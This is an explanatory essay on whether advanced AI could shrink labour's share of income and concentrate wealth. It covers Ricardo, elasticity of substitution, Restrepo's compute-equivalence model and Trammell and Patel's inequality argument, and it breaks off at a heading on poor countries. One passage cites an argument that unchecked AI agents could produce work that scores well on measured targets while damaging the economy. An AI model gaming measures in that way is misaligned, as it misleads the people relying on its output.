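# Could advanced AI concentrate wealth and reduce human work to serving AI systems?

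## The question and the economics needed to follow it

The distributional economics of advanced AI is the study of who would receive the income, and what people would do for a living, if machines could do most of the work people are now paid to do. Economists study it using models of growth and automation, and the oldest argument dates back to the cotton mills of the early nineteenth century.

In the scenario behind most of the worry, AI systems write the software, design the products, keep the accounts, and use robots to run the factories and lorries. The companies and investors who own the data centres, robots and models receive most of the income. People still work, but at small jobs that support the machines, such as unjamming a sorting arm, checking a doubtful photograph, or signing for a delivery because the law requires a person's name on the form. The term "economic gravity well"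 describes the ownership side of this scenario, in which wealth flows to those who already own AI capital, and the more they own, the more wealth they attract.

### Four claims in one scenario

The scenario combines four claims: labour's share of income falls, wages fall, ownership concentrates, and human work comes to serve AI systems. People who argue about it often switch between these claims, although any one of them can be true while the others are false.

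The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to pay for work. The rest is the capital share, where capital means everything productive that can be owned apart from human labour, such as machines, software, buildings, data centres and robots. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the US labour share at 60% today. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If AI triples output to 300 while the labour share halves to 30%, workers receive 90. Their total pay rises by half even though their share of income falls, and the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 210. Total pay can also fall while the labour share stays the same. If a slump cuts output from 100 to 80 and the labour share remains 60%, pay drops from 60 to 48.

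Concentrated ownership of capital is also distinct from a fall in the labour share. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of two private firms that grow 60–80% of America's carrots. This barely affects income inequality, because carrots generate so little of the country's income. Similarly, capital in developed countries has historically earned between 20% and 40% of income, so even if a handful of families owned all of it, people would still receive most income as wages. The essay concedes that this reasoning does not extend to the families' political power. Conversely, if capital earned 95% of income and every citizen owned an equal share of it, the labour share would have collapsed without any concentration of ownership.

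Service to AI systems, the last of the four, can mean that AI systems direct a person's work, as when a dispatching program gives a courier every instruction. It can also mean that they use the work as an input, as when a specialist corrects a model's answers to provide training data, or that they buy it to further their own goals, as an AI agent might by hiring people. None of these arrangements determines what the work pays. If demand from data centres drew in more electricians and doubled their wages, more people would be serving AI systems and earning more for it. Conversely, labour could receive only 2% of income in an economy where every remaining worker was a nanny, a footballer or a priest, and none served AI systems.

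### Tasks, marginal products and pay

Recent models of automation mostly break production into tasks. Korinek and colleagues define a task as a type of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's medical history. They count each performance of a task separately, since a firm may use AI for some contracts and not for others. Firms give each piece of work to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, each review costs $50. A firm won't use software that needs $60 of computing per review, however good it is, but will use it if the computing costs $40. The tasks machines can do may therefore differ from the tasks firms use them for. Full automation, as economists use the term here, means that machines can do every economically valuable task, whether or not they are cheaper than people.

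A worker's wage depends on the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output that one more worker brings when everything else stays the same. A firm gains by hiring as long as the next worker adds more than the wage, so competition between firms pushes the wage towards what that worker adds. Capital also has a marginal product, which normally falls as capital accumulates. For example, a third hammer adds much less to a carpenter's output than the first.

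No theorem guarantees that pay rises with output per worker, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Imagine ten people at handlooms who weave 100 yards of cloth a day, where an eleventh would add ten more. The owner installs power looms that produce 200 yards with the same ten people, though two would be enough to mind the machines. Output per worker has doubled, but the marginal product of labour, which is the output added by one more worker, has dropped to zero because anyone beyond the second adds nothing. Wages in the trade can then hold up only if the owner buys more looms, if other industries are hiring, or if new kinds of work appear. Acemoglu and Johnson add that bargaining power also matters, since workers with no vote and no legal right to organise may get little of the gain even when technology favours them.

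### One number and what follows from it

How the split of income between labour and capital responds to more machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* describes the two extremes. An elasticity of zero means production needs its inputs in fixed proportions (one lorry, one driver), and an infinite elasticity means a machine can always replace a worker at the same rate.

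In 2014, Larry Summers posed the practical question, which *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, And The Low-Frequency Panel Model* quotes at its start. If capital grows by 1% and everything else stays fixed, does the return to a unit of capital, relative to the return to a unit of labour, fall by more or less than 1%? Capital owners as a group lose ground to workers if it falls by more, because the lower return outweighs the larger quantity of capital, and they gain ground if it falls by less.

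The formula follows directly. Write K for capital, L for labour and s for the elasticity. A 1% rise in capital per worker raises capital's income relative to labour's by 1% through sheer quantity and lowers it by 1/s per cent through the fall in relative returns. The net effect is 1 − 1/s, which is the same as (s − 1)/s. When s stays constant, therefore,

capital share ÷ labour share = c × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

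where c is a constant that depends on the technology. Below an elasticity of 1 the exponent is negative, and more capital shrinks capital's own share of income; economists call such inputs gross complements. Above 1 the exponent is positive, more capital enlarges capital's share, and the inputs are gross substitutes. At exactly 1 the shares never move.

Take an economy where capital earns 40% and labour 60%, a ratio of 0.67, and let capital per worker rise tenfold. With s at 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its former value and capital's share drops to about 6%. With s at 2 the exponent is one half. The ratio then rises by the square root of ten, to about 2.1, and capital's share climbs to about 68%. The same production function also gives output and pay, if the workforce and the technology stay as they were:

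| Elasticity (s) | Capital share after | Output | Average wage | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | × 1.6 | × 2.4 | × 0.24 |
| 1 | 40% | × 2.5 | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| 2 | 68% | × 3.5 | × 1.9 | × 5.9 |
| Infinite | 87% | × 4.6 | × 1.0 | × 10 |

In the top row, capital owners hold ten times as much capital but earn a quarter of what they did. *Capital in the 22nd Century* compares them to the owners of wells in a desert. Any one owner gains by digging another well, but once they have all dug, water is so plentiful that their combined income has fallen and everyone else gets cheap water. With s at 2, the labour share falls by almost half while the average wage nearly doubles, so the first claim again holds without the second. The average wage doesn't fall in any row. In a model this simple, accumulating capital cannot by itself cut the average wage, so arguments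 for an absolute fall in pay must all add something, such as scarce land or machines that draw equipment away from workers.

Better machines count in the formula as more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) multiplies the capital stock by a technology term, so a robot that works twice as fast counts as two robots. The elasticity depends on current technology, so new technology can change it. Most estimates put it below 1 for the economy so far. Trammell and Korinek's central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, or in terms of the table, whether the economy will move from the top row towards the bottom.

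### Ricardo and the long calm after him

The cotton industry went through both kinds of automation within a lifetime. Acemoglu and Johnson report that in the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours. Many spinners lost their trade, but the cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand. Thousands of former spinners became weavers, and the years from about 1780 to 1800 were a golden age for handloom weavers. Then power looms spread, and weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

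David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, lived through both phases. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he said that his opinions had changed and that machines were "often very injurious" to workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably moved him, though nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind.

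His argument rests on an example in which a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replace the wages and leave him £2,000 of profit. One year he has half the workers build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000, so he is no worse off, but the fund that employs workers has fallen by more than half.

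In this example the output of goods shrinks, but nearly everyone who expects AI to displace workers also expects output to grow. Another of Ricardo's examples is closer to the modern worry. A farmer with a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them would keep horses that do more for him, so he replaces the fifty men with horses. The demand for men falls, even though the country's total revenue may rise. Ricardo did not conclude that governments should discourage machines. He expected cheaper goods to let the rich save more and in time hire more. He also listed a greater demand for "menial servants" among the consolations, so small services for the owners of machines were already part of his account. He thought workers should hope that landlords and capitalists would spend their incomes on retainers rather than on carriages and fine clothes.

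Ricardo's published pessimism was limited because he assumed that machines need people to build and work them. He set that assumption aside in a private letter to J. R. McCulloch, who had objected to the new chapter. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) names McCulloch as a leading advocate of the "compensation theory", the view that the savings from machinery create new demand, which re-employs displaced workers. In the letter, dated 30 June 1821 and now in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, Ricardo replied that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour, and "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist". He was assuming full automation, and his conclusion is the most extreme form of the scenario at the head of this section.

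Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, restates Ricardo's conclusion in modern terms as "capital-biased technological change", which can lower wages while raising national income. He adds that economists still disagree about whether Ricardo was right about British workers as a whole, partly because there is little data. They agree on what happened to the weavers and that a recovery came later. Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared gains from about 1850, too late for most of the people the looms had displaced.

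After that the worry lost much of its force among economists, largely because the labour share was so stable. In the United States, according to VoxEU, it stayed between 63% and 65% of business output outside farming for more than a century, through electrification, the motor car and the early computer, and began to slip only around 2000. John Maynard Keynes called this stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and Nicholas Kaldor later made it the first of his standard facts about growth. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* quotes Robert Solow's suggestion that, like most miracles, it might be an optical illusion. Still, a century in which pay rose roughly in step with output is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines steadily crowd workers out. It is what one would expect if production needs both workers and machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century* compares them to left and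 right shoes, on which spending grows together. But all of this evidence comes from machines that needed people to work them, so it cannot show what happens when machines no longer need people.

### The main positions

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that once AI can do all valuable work, almost all income will eventually go to the owners of compute (the computing resources available to run AI systems), although total wages will end up higher than before AI. *Capital in the 22nd Century* holds that, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, ownership will then concentrate without limit unless governments tax capital heavily. A darker view of work is that AI systems will manage or buy most of the labour that people can still sell.

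On the other side, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects "weak links" to delay the large gains from AI for a long time. These are tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back everything else, and they would keep human work scarce and valuable in the meantime. Korinek and Trammell report Korinek's conjecture that people may keep paying for other people even after full automation, in areas such as childcare, sport, the arts and religion. Acemoglu and Johnson think the outcome is open and depends on whether firms use AI to create new tasks for workers or only to replace them, and on whether workers have the power to claim a share of the gains.

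## The case that income will go to the owners of computing power

Restrepo, like Ricardo in his letter to McCulloch, assumes that machinery can do all the work people do. He reaches a milder conclusion than Ricardo, that people could still earn wages, though their wages would no longer keep pace with output. He wrote the paper, dated October 2025, for a conference volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation of academic economists. In it he discloses that he has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

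### Restrepo's premises

Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. Write α for the compute a machine needs to match one person at a given task. The amount of work done on that task is then

work done = people + compute ÷ α

If it takes 10 units of compute to match one lawyer at legal research, 3 lawyers and 50 units of compute can do the work of 8 lawyers. The compute needed to match one worker, α, is infinite for work that no machine can do.

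The model assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that total compute, though limited at any moment, grows without bound. Machines need not do everything under these assumptions, since people keep a task if its α is so large that the compute is better used elsewhere.

Physical work fits the finite-α premise as long as computers can control machines, and Restrepo counts the energy this takes together with the compute. Work that depends on social interaction is harder to fit. Restrepo grants that a human therapist may offer something a machine lacks, but asks whether a patient would still insist on one if an AI system had the skill of the world's best therapists, was available at any hour and never tired. If enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, a preference for people is a high but finite α in the model.

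For the growth of compute he relies on history. By his figures, the world's computers could perform 10^15 operations per second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and about 10^21 now, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an eventual 10^54. Estimates for a single human brain run from 10^16 to 10^18. (Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 as the total for all human brains, which is a mistake.)

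### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited economic growth requires either the quantity of that task or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit. He suggests energy, food, shelter, logistics, science and national security as examples. The quantity of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price rising indefinitely. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and possibly that of academic economists. He thinks people would value having more of these things but would not treat a shortage as a crisis.

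Restrepo uses "bottleneck" to mean a task that a growing economy needs more of, whoever does it, but the word has caused some confusion. Benzell and Fradkin, two economists of technology, discuss his paper in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Fradkin, who attended the conference, recalls that other participants used the word for a step in production that machines cannot yet do, and wanted Restrepo to choose another.

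The definition of a bottleneck is broader than Benzell's reading, which equates bottlenecks with gross complements and supplementary work with gross substitutes. Suppose people supply a fixed amount of one service while machines supply ever more of everything else, with a constant elasticity of substitution of 2. Output can grow without any more of the human service, but the value of one more hour of it still rises without limit, so the service is a bottleneck. The same holds at any finite elasticity. Work is supplementary only if demand for it levels off, so that beyond some point buyers won't pay more for, say, another evening of live music, however rich the economy becomes.

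Machines eventually do some of the work in every bottleneck task. The economy could always spread its compute evenly over all tasks, so output grows at least in proportion to compute. If only people did one of the bottleneck tasks, their limited number would keep the amount of it done from growing as fast as output. The value of an extra unit of the task would then rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to produce it, and firms would bring in machines. People may keep working alongside the machines, but comparative advantage does not reserve any bottleneck task for people alone.

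### From a product to a sum

A small economy shows what changes when machines become able to do the last kind of work that only people could do. Suppose its output is √(design × care), where design and care are the amounts of each kind of work done. It has 100 people, who can only do care, and one unit of compute does as much work as one person on any task machines can do. At first machines can only do design, so output is √(compute × 100). Later they become able to do care as well.

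| Compute | Output, machines do design only | Wage | Labour share | Output, machines do both | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 50% | 500,050 | 0.5 | 0.01% |

While machines can do design but not care, more compute produces more design, which makes each hour of care more valuable. Wages therefore rise in step with output, and labour keeps half the income. Once machines can do both, the 100 people count as 100 more units of compute. With 10,000 units of compute, the economy has 10,100 units in all, which it divides evenly between design and care, and output is half the total. An extra worker then adds 0.5 to output, the same as an extra unit of compute, however much compute there already is.

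Restrepo proves that this happens for any production function in which doubling all inputs doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of all workers)

where A is the output that one more unit of compute brings. A worker who does a task that would otherwise take α units of compute frees those units for other uses, so competing employers will pay A × α. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds another term to the sum, but it has a ceiling and does not hold back growth.

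### What a worker can earn

Most people can do more than one kind of work, and they earn the most from whichever kind saves the most compute. A bookkeeper who also coaches gymnastics, for example, will coach if an hour of coaching takes a machine a thousand times as much compute as an hour of bookkeeping. Pay would then depend on how much compute a machine needs to match a person's abilities, and the abilities that need the most may not be the ones that take years of schooling. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 operations for reasoning by a language model and 10^15 to 10^18 for handling objects or moving through a room. On those figures, a good furniture mover could earn more than a good analyst.

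Wages stay above zero because compute always has other uses. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, rates Nvidia's H100 chip at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At the low estimate for the brain, a person is equivalent to about five such chips. If each rented for $2 an hour, nobody would pay that person more than $10 an hour for work the chips could do. At the high estimate, the person is equivalent to 500 chips, and the ceiling is $1,000 an hour. The model does not determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

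Better algorithms do not lower this ceiling if they improve everything equally. If α halved for every task, each worker would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the wage would stay the same. Wages fall in an occupation when machines improve more at its work than at other work.

People who do the work that machines leave alone earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replicate it. Suppose replicating an hour of a potter's work takes $20 of compute, and potters still do all the pottery. An hour of their work must then be worth less than $20, because above that price firms would start using compute. Restrepo explains that so many people already do such work that its price is too low for firms to automate it. It can offer stable jobs, but not pay that keeps rising. Restrepo raises only as an "intriguing possibility" the idea that most jobs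 will escape automation because they don't matter enough, though Lichtenberg reports it as the paper's finding. If every task turns out to be a bottleneck, machines will do all of them.

The flat wage in the table assumes that technology stops improving once AGI exists. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets machines do research as well, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. If compute grows by 20% a year and research becomes four times as hard each time technology doubles, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. By the same equations, wages also grow by 10% a year, because better technology raises the value of everything a worker does. Workers could become much richer even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo's proof that total wages do not fall below their pre-AI level assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce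 inputs.

### How labour's share shrinks

Labour's share of income can be no larger than workers' share of all computing power, human and artificial:

labour share ≤ workers' compute-equivalent ÷ (total compute + workers' compute-equivalent)

Take four billion workers, each equivalent to 10^16 operations per second. Together they amount to 4 × 10^25. If the world's computers also reach 4 × 10^25, labour gets at most half of all income. If the computers then grow a hundredfold, to 4 × 10^27, labour gets at most about 1%. Each worker still earns the same for every unit of compute saved, while total output is about 50 times larger. The high estimate for the brain delays this but does not prevent it:

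| Total compute (operations per second) | Largest labour share at 10^16 per worker | Largest labour share at 10^18 per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 × 10^27 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 × 10^29 | 0.01% | 1% |

The paper's title comes from this arithmetic. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse. In the 1% case, output would fall by half a per cent.

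The world still has far less computing power than these totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 20 million, or 4 × 10^22 operations per second, which is a thousandth of the low figure for the human workforce. At that level, labour would receive 99.9% of income under the formula, but its actual share in the United States is about 60%. The formula assumes that machines can already do every bottleneck task and that compute is the only capital. Today, most capital income comes from buildings, ordinary machinery and other assets that the model leaves out.

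### Gradual and jagged transitions

How workers fare during the transition depends on whether chips or algorithms are scarcer. Restrepo analyzes the two extreme cases, assuming that all work is a bottleneck and that more of one input raises the value of the others.

If compute is scarce, people know how to automate a task long before it pays to do so. Firms wait until the wage rises to the cost of the compute, and within each occupation they first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers gradually move from those tasks to the remaining ones. Their wage dips while they move, then recovers, until machines reach the most demanding task the workers can do. From then on, their wage follows the price of compute, and total wages rise throughout the whole process.

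If algorithms are scarce, firms already have the compute to automate each task as soon as someone finds a way. People whose work machines can't yet do earn a large premium, because the economy needs more of what only they can do. They lose it suddenly when machines can do the last of their tasks. In the design-and-care economy, suppose compute has reached 10,000 before anyone can automate care. Carers earn 5 each. When the method arrives, their wage drops to 0.5, output jumps from 1,000 to 5,050, and the income of compute owners rises from 500 to 5,000. Had the method existed from the start, machines would have begun to share the care work as soon as compute passed 100, and the wage would never have exceeded 0.5, so carers would have avoided the sudden drop but missed the years of high pay.

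Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the jagged path. He cites construction workers on data centres, who earn about 32% more than those on other building projects, and some electricians who make $260,000 a year. But wages also rise on the gradual path in work that machines have not yet reached, so these premiums are consistent with both paths. A shortage of compute for existing uses would better distinguish them, and there are signs of one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Restrepo, in *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his conference talk, suggests that the most valuable uses, such as science, could absorb so much compute that AI spreads slowly elsewhere. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the official response to the paper,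 expect a mixture of the two paths because tasks differ widely in the compute and new algorithms they require.

### If one essential task stays human

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace people in everything. They argue that spectators care about sport because humans are struggling and achieving something, and that it is hard to say how much compute would replace that. Restrepo accepts in his slides that the value of sport and some art comes from watching people, but he doubts that such things are bottlenecks, because they compete with AI-generated entertainment and their value varies by culture (Tom Brady, the American football star, "would be a poor Colombian"). He adds that even an art everyone considered infinitely valuable would bring rising wages to only a few people. Few workers would gain in that case, but labour's share would never reach zero if a few hundred performers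 took a constant fraction of all spending, however badly everyone else did.

This exchange weakens the finite-α premise but does little damage to the model. Thompson and colleagues point out that output can keep growing without machines doing every task, as long as they do a large enough set of them. Restrepo's result still holds if humans do work outside that set, provided the value of that work stays bounded. The result fails if even one task is both a bottleneck and impossible to automate.

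Bara shows how badly it fails with a case in which some essential physical task has an infinite α, and physical and cognitive work combine with an elasticity of exactly 1. Labour's share then settles at a constant, the weight of physical work in production, however much compute accumulates. With an elasticity below 1, compute would become so plentiful relative to the human task that labour's share would rise towards 100%. The theorem does not depend on Bara's numerical example, in which people keep doing physical work for 92 years. That example treats an estimate of the world's compute per second as if it were compute per year, and it assumes a workforce of only half a million people.

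Labour's share of income can also fall towards zero even if some work always remains for people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation runs faster than capital can accumulate, wages stop growing and labour's share approaches zero. At an intermediate pace, wages keep growing and the share approaches one. If automation is slow, the share settles at a constant. The speed of automation can therefore matter as much as whether it is ever complete.

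Checking the machines' work may be another essential human task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification limits growth. If AI agents multiply faster than people can check them, they produce work that scores well on whatever is measured but damages the economy. Restrepo rules this out by defining his AI systems as needing no human guidance. The objection holds only if machines never learn to verify each other's work reliably.

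### Competition and other scarce inputs

Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which workers and compute each earn what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain enough political power to change how income is divided. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, already held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have millions of shareholders, so the figure is weak evidence of who receives the income, but such concentration makes perfect competition a doubtful assumption. An employer with few rivals could pay workers less than the value of the compute they save and keep the difference. Labour's share would then be even lower than in Restrepo's formula. Laws or unions that kept certain jobs for people could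 raise labour's share.

The model also contains no land, minerals or ordinary machinery. Thompson and colleagues note that scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth even if machines did all the work. Part of the income would then go to mine owners and landlords instead of compute owners, which would not help workers. Benzell and Fradkin raise the more worrying possibility that investors who build a robot are forgoing tools or training that would have made a person more productive. Restrepo's model omits this loss because its workers need no equipment.

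### How soon the limit matters

In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income goes to zero only as compute goes to infinity. Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessors became 52% faster each year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% faster each year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also point out that a task may be possible to automate long before it is worth automating. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It projected that people would remain cheaper at many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

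So far, spending has made up for much of the slowdown in chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and predicts that faster growth in compute would require "dramatic economic changes".

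Labour's share could become very small even with finite compute. If compute stopped growing at 4 × 10^27, the share would stay at 1% or less on the low estimate for the brain. That is 100,000 times today's compute, and reaching it would take about 12 years at the recent growth rate or 63 years at 20% a year. The high estimate requires a hundred times more compute, which would take 17 or 88 years at the same rates. Growth on this scale would require far more efficient chips. Even matching the human workforce on the low estimate would take 20 billion H100s, which at 700 watts each would draw about 14 terawatts, or most of the energy humanity now uses in all forms.

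Benzell and Fradkin both doubt that a result about the infinite future is much of a guide to the next hundred years. Benzell sees a more than 90% chance that labour's share of income will fall very far within a century of AGI, perhaps to 5%, 10% or 20%. He puts the chance of a share below 1% at less than 10%, and Fradkin also thinks it unlikely. Neither changed his view after working through the paper. One of their reasons is that machines might take over 90% of jobs, then 95%, then 97%, and the few jobs left could be so essential that the people who do them still earn a sizeable part of all income.

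## The case that wealth will concentrate in few hands

In Restrepo's model, almost all income goes to the owners of compute, but the model doesn't specify who they are. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, and the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that ownership will start out very unequal and become more so. They revive a well-known theory of inequality that they think was wrong about the past.

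The theory comes from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-first Century*, which argues that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock, such as a major war, destroys large fortunes. The rich save a larger part of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, because a large fund can hire better managers and choose from more kinds of investment. Piketty gives the example of American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

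If one fortune grows faster than the others, its share of all capital rises. For its share of all income to rise too, capital's share of national income must not fall too much as capital accumulates. That depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

### Why the spiral failed in the past

Piketty believed that capital and labour had been gross substitutes for centuries. Trammell and Patel agree with most other economists that the two have been gross complements. When they are complements, saving by the rich lowers the total income of capital owners and raises wages, which narrows the income gap.

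The statistical evidence favours this view. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and estimated a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. These averaged 0.9, but the team attributes the size of that average to publication bias and two problems of method, and estimates 0.3 after correcting for them. Both teams place the elasticity below 1.

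Trammell and Patel add two pieces of historical evidence that suggest labour has been the scarce input. The first is that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do a worker's job, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would concentrate on robots. The second is that the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. If machines could build more machines without people, every improvement in technology could permanently raise the growth rate.

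Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, which had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century. If capital and labor were complements, scarce capital should have earned a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation of capital in those decades may explain the dip. They also cite a 2014 analysis by Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing and adjusted for depreciation and prices. In his figures, the capital stock and capital's share of income moved in opposite directions, as complementarity predicts.

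All these estimates describe machines that need people, but Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to pass 1 once machines can do everything. They think this can happen without machines replacing every singer or footballer, as long as each human product has a machine-made alternative that buyers find fairly close. Spending then won't flow to the human version as the machine version becomes cheap.

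### Who would own the machines

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution and at 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If capital earned all the income, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

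However, people hold different mixes of assets. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and it is usually their own home. An ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy, and the very rich will not bid for it. It is also not mainly a claim on land, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares stand to gain far more from automation, and their ownership is highly unequal, with a Gini coefficient over 0.9.

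Ownership of young private companies is even more concentrated. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of intangible assets, such as unpublished technology, which large investors can inspect but small ones cannot. Much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand very quickly while still private, so most savers miss it. But founders and early employees share in it, and their new fortunes regularly overtake old ones. That turnover would end if AI systems founded the companies, because the AI founders would be capital that someone already owned.

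Trammell has since become less worried about private markets. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he noted that private companies still made up well under 20% of the market value of sizeable American firms. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares soon and thought AI could make it cheaper to comply with disclosure rules. If he is right, ordinary savers could earn nearly the same returns as the rich, and the spiral would depend mostly on differences in saving.

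### Two fortunes over sixty years

Suppose two families live entirely on their returns, one with $10 million and the other with $1 million. The poorer family earns 8% a year and saves half of what it earns, so its fortune grows by 4% a year. The table shows how many times larger the richer family's fortune becomes under different assumptions about that family.

| The richer family | Growth of its fortune | Ratio at the start | After 30 years | After 60 years |
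|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 8%, saves half | 4% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Earns 10%, saves half | 5% | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| Earns 8%, saves three quarters | 6% | 10 | 18 | 31 |
| Earns 10%, saves three quarters | 7.5% | 10 | 27 | 73 |

The poorer family also grows richer. After 60 years it has $10.5 million, more than the richer family had at the start, but in the bottom row the richer family then has about $770 million.

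Wages narrow the income gap between such families today. At a return of 8%, if each family also earned $100,000 a year from work, their first-year incomes would be $900,000 and $180,000, a ratio of five to one. Without wages, the ratio would be ten to one in that first year. The table leaves out the way saving corrects inequality when capital and labor are complements, because Trammell and Patel think full automation would end that correction.

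Spendthrift heirs can also narrow the gap. If one of them spent nine tenths of the richer family's money in year 60, the ratio would fall from 73 to about 7. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen less often, because people may live much longer and trusts can pass wealth on without letting heirs spend it quickly. Heirs who squandered a fortune could never earn it back from work. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but this rule would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

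Wealth can also concentrate because investors take different amounts of risk. Suppose anyone can repeatedly make an investment that has equal odds of tripling the money put in or losing it all. A person who stakes everything each time soon has nothing. A person who stakes half their wealth typically ends up where they began, since a win doubles their wealth and a loss halves it. Staking a quarter gives typical growth of about 6% a round, the most this investment allows. The Kelly rule finds this best stake by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

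Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, doubts that the rich will keep saving. In the interview with Patel, he argued that people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration and then spend it, as the magnates who built libraries did. If owners tired of what machines could make, returns would also fall and saving would become less attractive. Trammell replied that a few exceptions would be enough to concentrate wealth. People who never tire of owning more save more, so they eventually hold most of the wealth, and their wants then largely determine what the economy produces. He thinks such people have always existed, and that they don't already own most of the wealth only because their heirs or foundations spent the money. His reply is convincing if fortunes can grow undisturbed for long enough, but no family has yet kept one growing that long.

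### Poor countries

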